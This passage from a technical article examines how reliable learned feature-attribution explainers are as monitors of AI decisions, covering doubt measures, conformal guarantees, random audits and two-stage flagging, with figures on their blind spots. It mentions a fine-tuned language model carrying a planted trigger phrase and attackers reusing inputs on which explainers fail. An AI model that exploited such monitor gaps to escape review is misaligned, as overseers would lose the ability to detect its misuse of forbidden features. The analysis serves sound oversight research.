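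The weight $\lambda$ depends on the level of doubt. For each group of calibration inputs with similar doubt, the researchers choose the $\lambda$ that brings the mixture closest to a second sampled attribution. If the sampling errors average out to zero and are independent of each other and of the explainer's errors, this gives approximately

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + e^2}$$

where $e^2$ is the explainer's squared error and $\sigma^2$ is the sampler's. With an explainer error of 0.03 and a sampler error of 0.01, $\lambda$ is 0.25 and the mixture's error is 0.0075, lower than either.

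Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the method on two tabular datasets, covering people's incomes and the popularity of news articles, and two text datasets, Yelp reviews and Toxigen, which contains toxic and harmless statements. From each dataset, they used 2,000 examples for training, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The table shows the explainer's mean squared error before any mixing. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

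| Dataset | All inputs | Half with the least doubt | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

The doubt measures separated good explanations from bad ones well on the income and Toxigen data, but only slightly on the news data. On both text datasets, the small error-predicting network sorted inputs almost as well as an oracle with access to the true errors.

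Mixing the explainer's scores with sampled attributions also did better than discarding the scores. On the news and Toxigen data, the sampled attributions were less accurate than the explainer's, so replacing doubtful explanations with them increased the error, while mixing the two reduced it.

The worst explanations improved as well. When 20% of the Yelp reviews received a mixture, the worst 4% of explanations had a higher rank correlation with the reference than the worst 10% had before mixing. The improvement was even clearer on the income data. But the average correlation on Yelp was only about 0.2 for the explainer alone and a little over 0.3 after mixing for 20% of reviews, so many of the rankings must still have been poor. The doubt measures also target squared error, and the inputs with the largest squared errors don't always have the worst rankings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest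 training the error predictor on rank correlation if the user cares about ranking.

The savings depend on how many inputs need sampling. If the sampler takes $n$ runs per input and the coverage is $\alpha$, the average is $1 + (1-\alpha)n$ runs per input. Sampling 12 random orders for a 100-word review takes 1,201 runs, so sending 20% of reviews to the sampler takes about 241 runs per review on average, only a fivefold saving over sampling every review. Sending 1% would reduce the average to about 13.

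Mixing understates a feature's influence when the explainer has missed that feature entirely. If the correct score for gender is −0.3, the explainer's score is 0 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the mixture averages −0.225. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) offers an unbiased alternative, which fits a model to some of the sampled subset values and uses the remaining samples to correct that model's errors. For an overseer investigating one suspicious decision, an unbiased estimate is probably worth some extra noise.

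### Does the doubt measure work on new inputs?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues drew their calibration and test examples from the same datasets, so their results don't show whether the threshold still works when users' inputs differ from those in the datasets. Nobody seems to have tested this directly since.

Disagreement between explainers reveals only the errors they don't share. If a developer trained 20 explainers on those faulty spam labels, they would all give the same wrong attributions. Explainers that have never seen a legal contract could likewise make the same errors on contracts. The error predictor is also a learned network, so it could lose accuracy on new tasks, as VSTREAM did. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) warns that confidence estimates often degrade when the data changes.

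Changes to the explained model are even harder to catch. For an input-only explainer, both doubt measures depend only on the input, so neither changes when a developer fine-tunes the model.

The threshold can still help detect changes in the data without extra work. If 20% of the calibration inputs were above it and 60% of this week's inputs are, the data has probably changed. But even if the share stays at 20%, the explanations may no longer be accurate.

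Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) ran the closest later test, in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They measured the explained model's uncertainty instead of the explainer's. They added random noise to tabular data and called an explanation stable if the new feature ranking had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the original. They then kept only the half of the inputs on which the model was least uncertain. On rice and dried bean data, nearly all the remaining explanations were stable, compared with 88% and 81% of the full sets. On wine data, the share rose only from about 64% to 73.5%.

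The link between uncertainty and instability was weakest when the researchers shuffled feature values between examples. They caution that each dataset needs its own threshold, and they didn't test learned explainers. Uncertainty also isn't a reliable sign that a model is using improper evidence, because a model can be very confident while using it.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit on future ones. Suppose a developer has reference attributions for 999 calibration inputs, measures the explainer's error on each and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 950th is 0.08, there is at least a 95% chance that the error on the next input will be no more than 0.08. This holds if the new input comes from the same source as the others, because its error is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks. The method also works for an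 inaccurate explainer, but the limit will be higher.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new input with any calibration input would not change their joint probability. Calibrating on restaurant reviews therefore gives no guarantee for contracts.

Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression*, gave each feature's score its own interval. With ten features and a 95% guarantee for each, all ten intervals may be right for as few as half of the inputs. They also gave harder inputs wider intervals, but one measure of difficulty, which compares each input with its nearest neighbors, made the explainer slower than the exact method for decision trees it was meant to replace. Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2024), in *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction*,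 instead gave one interval for how similar the whole explanation is to the true Shapley values, which is more useful for deciding whether to trust the explanation.

Both methods need reference attributions for calibration. Computing 999 of them takes about 51 GPU hours at the 184 seconds per review that Yang and colleagues needed. The guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs, so an explainer can meet it and still be wrong about every rare bad case.

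#### Learned conformal explainers

The method in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) needs no reference attributions because it checks explanations against the classifier's own output. It keeps the highest-scored parts of an image and blanks out the rest. For each calibration image, it finds the highest score threshold at which the remaining parts still produce the original class. It then picks a threshold low enough to preserve the class for 95% of those images.

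Of the five explainers tested, FastSHAP generally needed the smallest regions to preserve the prediction. When the method kept whole segments of the image, FastSHAP's regions covered on average 24% of the picture for one set of animal photographs, but 95% for a set of flowers. KernelSHAP's regions covered about 95% or more on all six datasets, and regions that large explain almost nothing about the prediction.

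The results didn't always reach the promised 95%. With whole segments, FastSHAP's regions preserved the class for 90.5% to 98.5% of images, depending on the dataset. With individual pixels, the figure fell to 84.8% on Imagenette. This is probably because the theorem guarantees a low enough threshold, but adding more of an image doesn't always preserve the prediction. A region classified as "dog" may lose that label when the method adds part of the background.

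Even when the guarantee holds, it ensures only that the region is sufficient, not that the scores are accurate. Like the inclusion metric, it can therefore miss redundant evidence, such as a source tag next to a horse.

#### Explanation certificates

Shakhovska and colleagues propose certifying explanations alongside predictions. Their certificate combines a lower limit on faithfulness with an upper limit on how much the explanation changes when the input or conditions change slightly. They prove that checks on a model's ordinary predictions can't replace this certificate. The proof uses two models that differ only in how they treat a feature that is always zero in the test data. The models make identical predictions on that data, but their gradients differ, and they behave differently when the feature is nonzero.

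A learned explainer may not detect this difference. If zero is also the baseline, the feature's Shapley value is zero in both models for every test input, so an explainer trained on those values would learn nothing about the danger.

The certificate holds if the deployment data is exchangeable with the calibration data, or if the shift between them is limited and the developer can correct for it by reweighting. Far outside those conditions, no certificate holds, and the system is supposed to abstain. In the Telegram experiment, the researchers set conformal limits on the classifier's predictions with a target of 90%. The limits held for 93% of messages in January but only 82% by May, as the news changed. Limits on an explainer's errors depend on the same assumption, so a developer should keep recalibrating them on recent inputs.

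### What random audits can show

A simpler check is to pick outputs at random, compute their reference attributions and count the gross errors, such as a missed top feature. If the true rate of gross errors is $p$, the chance of finding none in 300 outputs is $(1-p)^{300}$. This equals 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so finding none gives a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the rate. Each output takes 184 seconds to audit, so 300 take about 15 GPU hours.

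Three hundred audits are a reasonable amount of work for ruling out a generally bad explainer. But over a million outputs, a 1% error rate would still mean 10,000 badly wrong explanations. The audits would also probably miss a problem that affects only one output in 10,000, as would the small test sets for FastSHAP and AT2.

Random audits are even less informative about inputs that somebody chose on purpose. Suppose an explainer fails on one ordinary input in 100,000. An attacker who finds such an input can submit it every time, so the failure rate for that attacker is 100%. Shakhovska and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem with predictions by fine-tuning a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on data with a planted trigger phrase. On clean data, the conformal limits held for 88% to 90% of messages, about the same as without planting. But the phrase changed the model's answer up to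 99% of the time, compared with 39% without planting.

### Sending flags to a slower method

Suppose 100 of a million outputs are bad, and the monitor catches 90% of them while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 bad outputs and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 0.9% of its flags are right.

A second stage can remove many of the false alarms. The overseer computes the compute-intensive attribution only for the 10,089 flagged outputs, which takes about 520 GPU hours at the speed above, compared with 51,000 for all one million outputs. If the second stage also catches 90% of the bad outputs it receives, the value of its flags depends on how often it repeats the first stage's false alarms.

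| Monitor | Bad outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second stage repeats 1% of false alarms | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Second stage repeats 20% of false alarms | 81 | 2,000 | 4% |

The last row may be closer to reality, because the explainer learned to imitate the slower method and probably shares some of its mistakes. The slower method's scores aren't the ground truth either, since hiding features can make them unstable, as *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) warns. If the flags concern one known feature, such as gender, changing it directly is better because that would take only about 10,000 runs and avoids hiding any features.

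Checking flagged outputs is also more likely to find bad ones than checking random samples. A random sample of 300 flags has a 93% chance of including at least one of the 90 bad outputs, compared with 3% for 300 outputs drawn from the full million. An overseer who can check only a small number of outputs should probably choose some at random, to track the overall error rate, and the rest from flags and new types of input.

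The second stage can't recover the 10 bad outputs that the explainer never flagged. They are among about 990,000 unflagged outputs, and a random audit of 300 of those would have a 0.3% chance of including one. The practical way to measure such misses is to run the monitor on models fine-tuned to rely on a forbidden feature, with an explainer fitted to each. If the monitor catches all of 300 independent cases where the feature made a difference, its miss rate on that kind of case is probably below 1%. This result doesn't cover kinds of reliance that the developer didn't think to plant, and the developer has to repeat the test after each change to the model. If training used the explainer's scores, the test should also include a newly fitted explainer.
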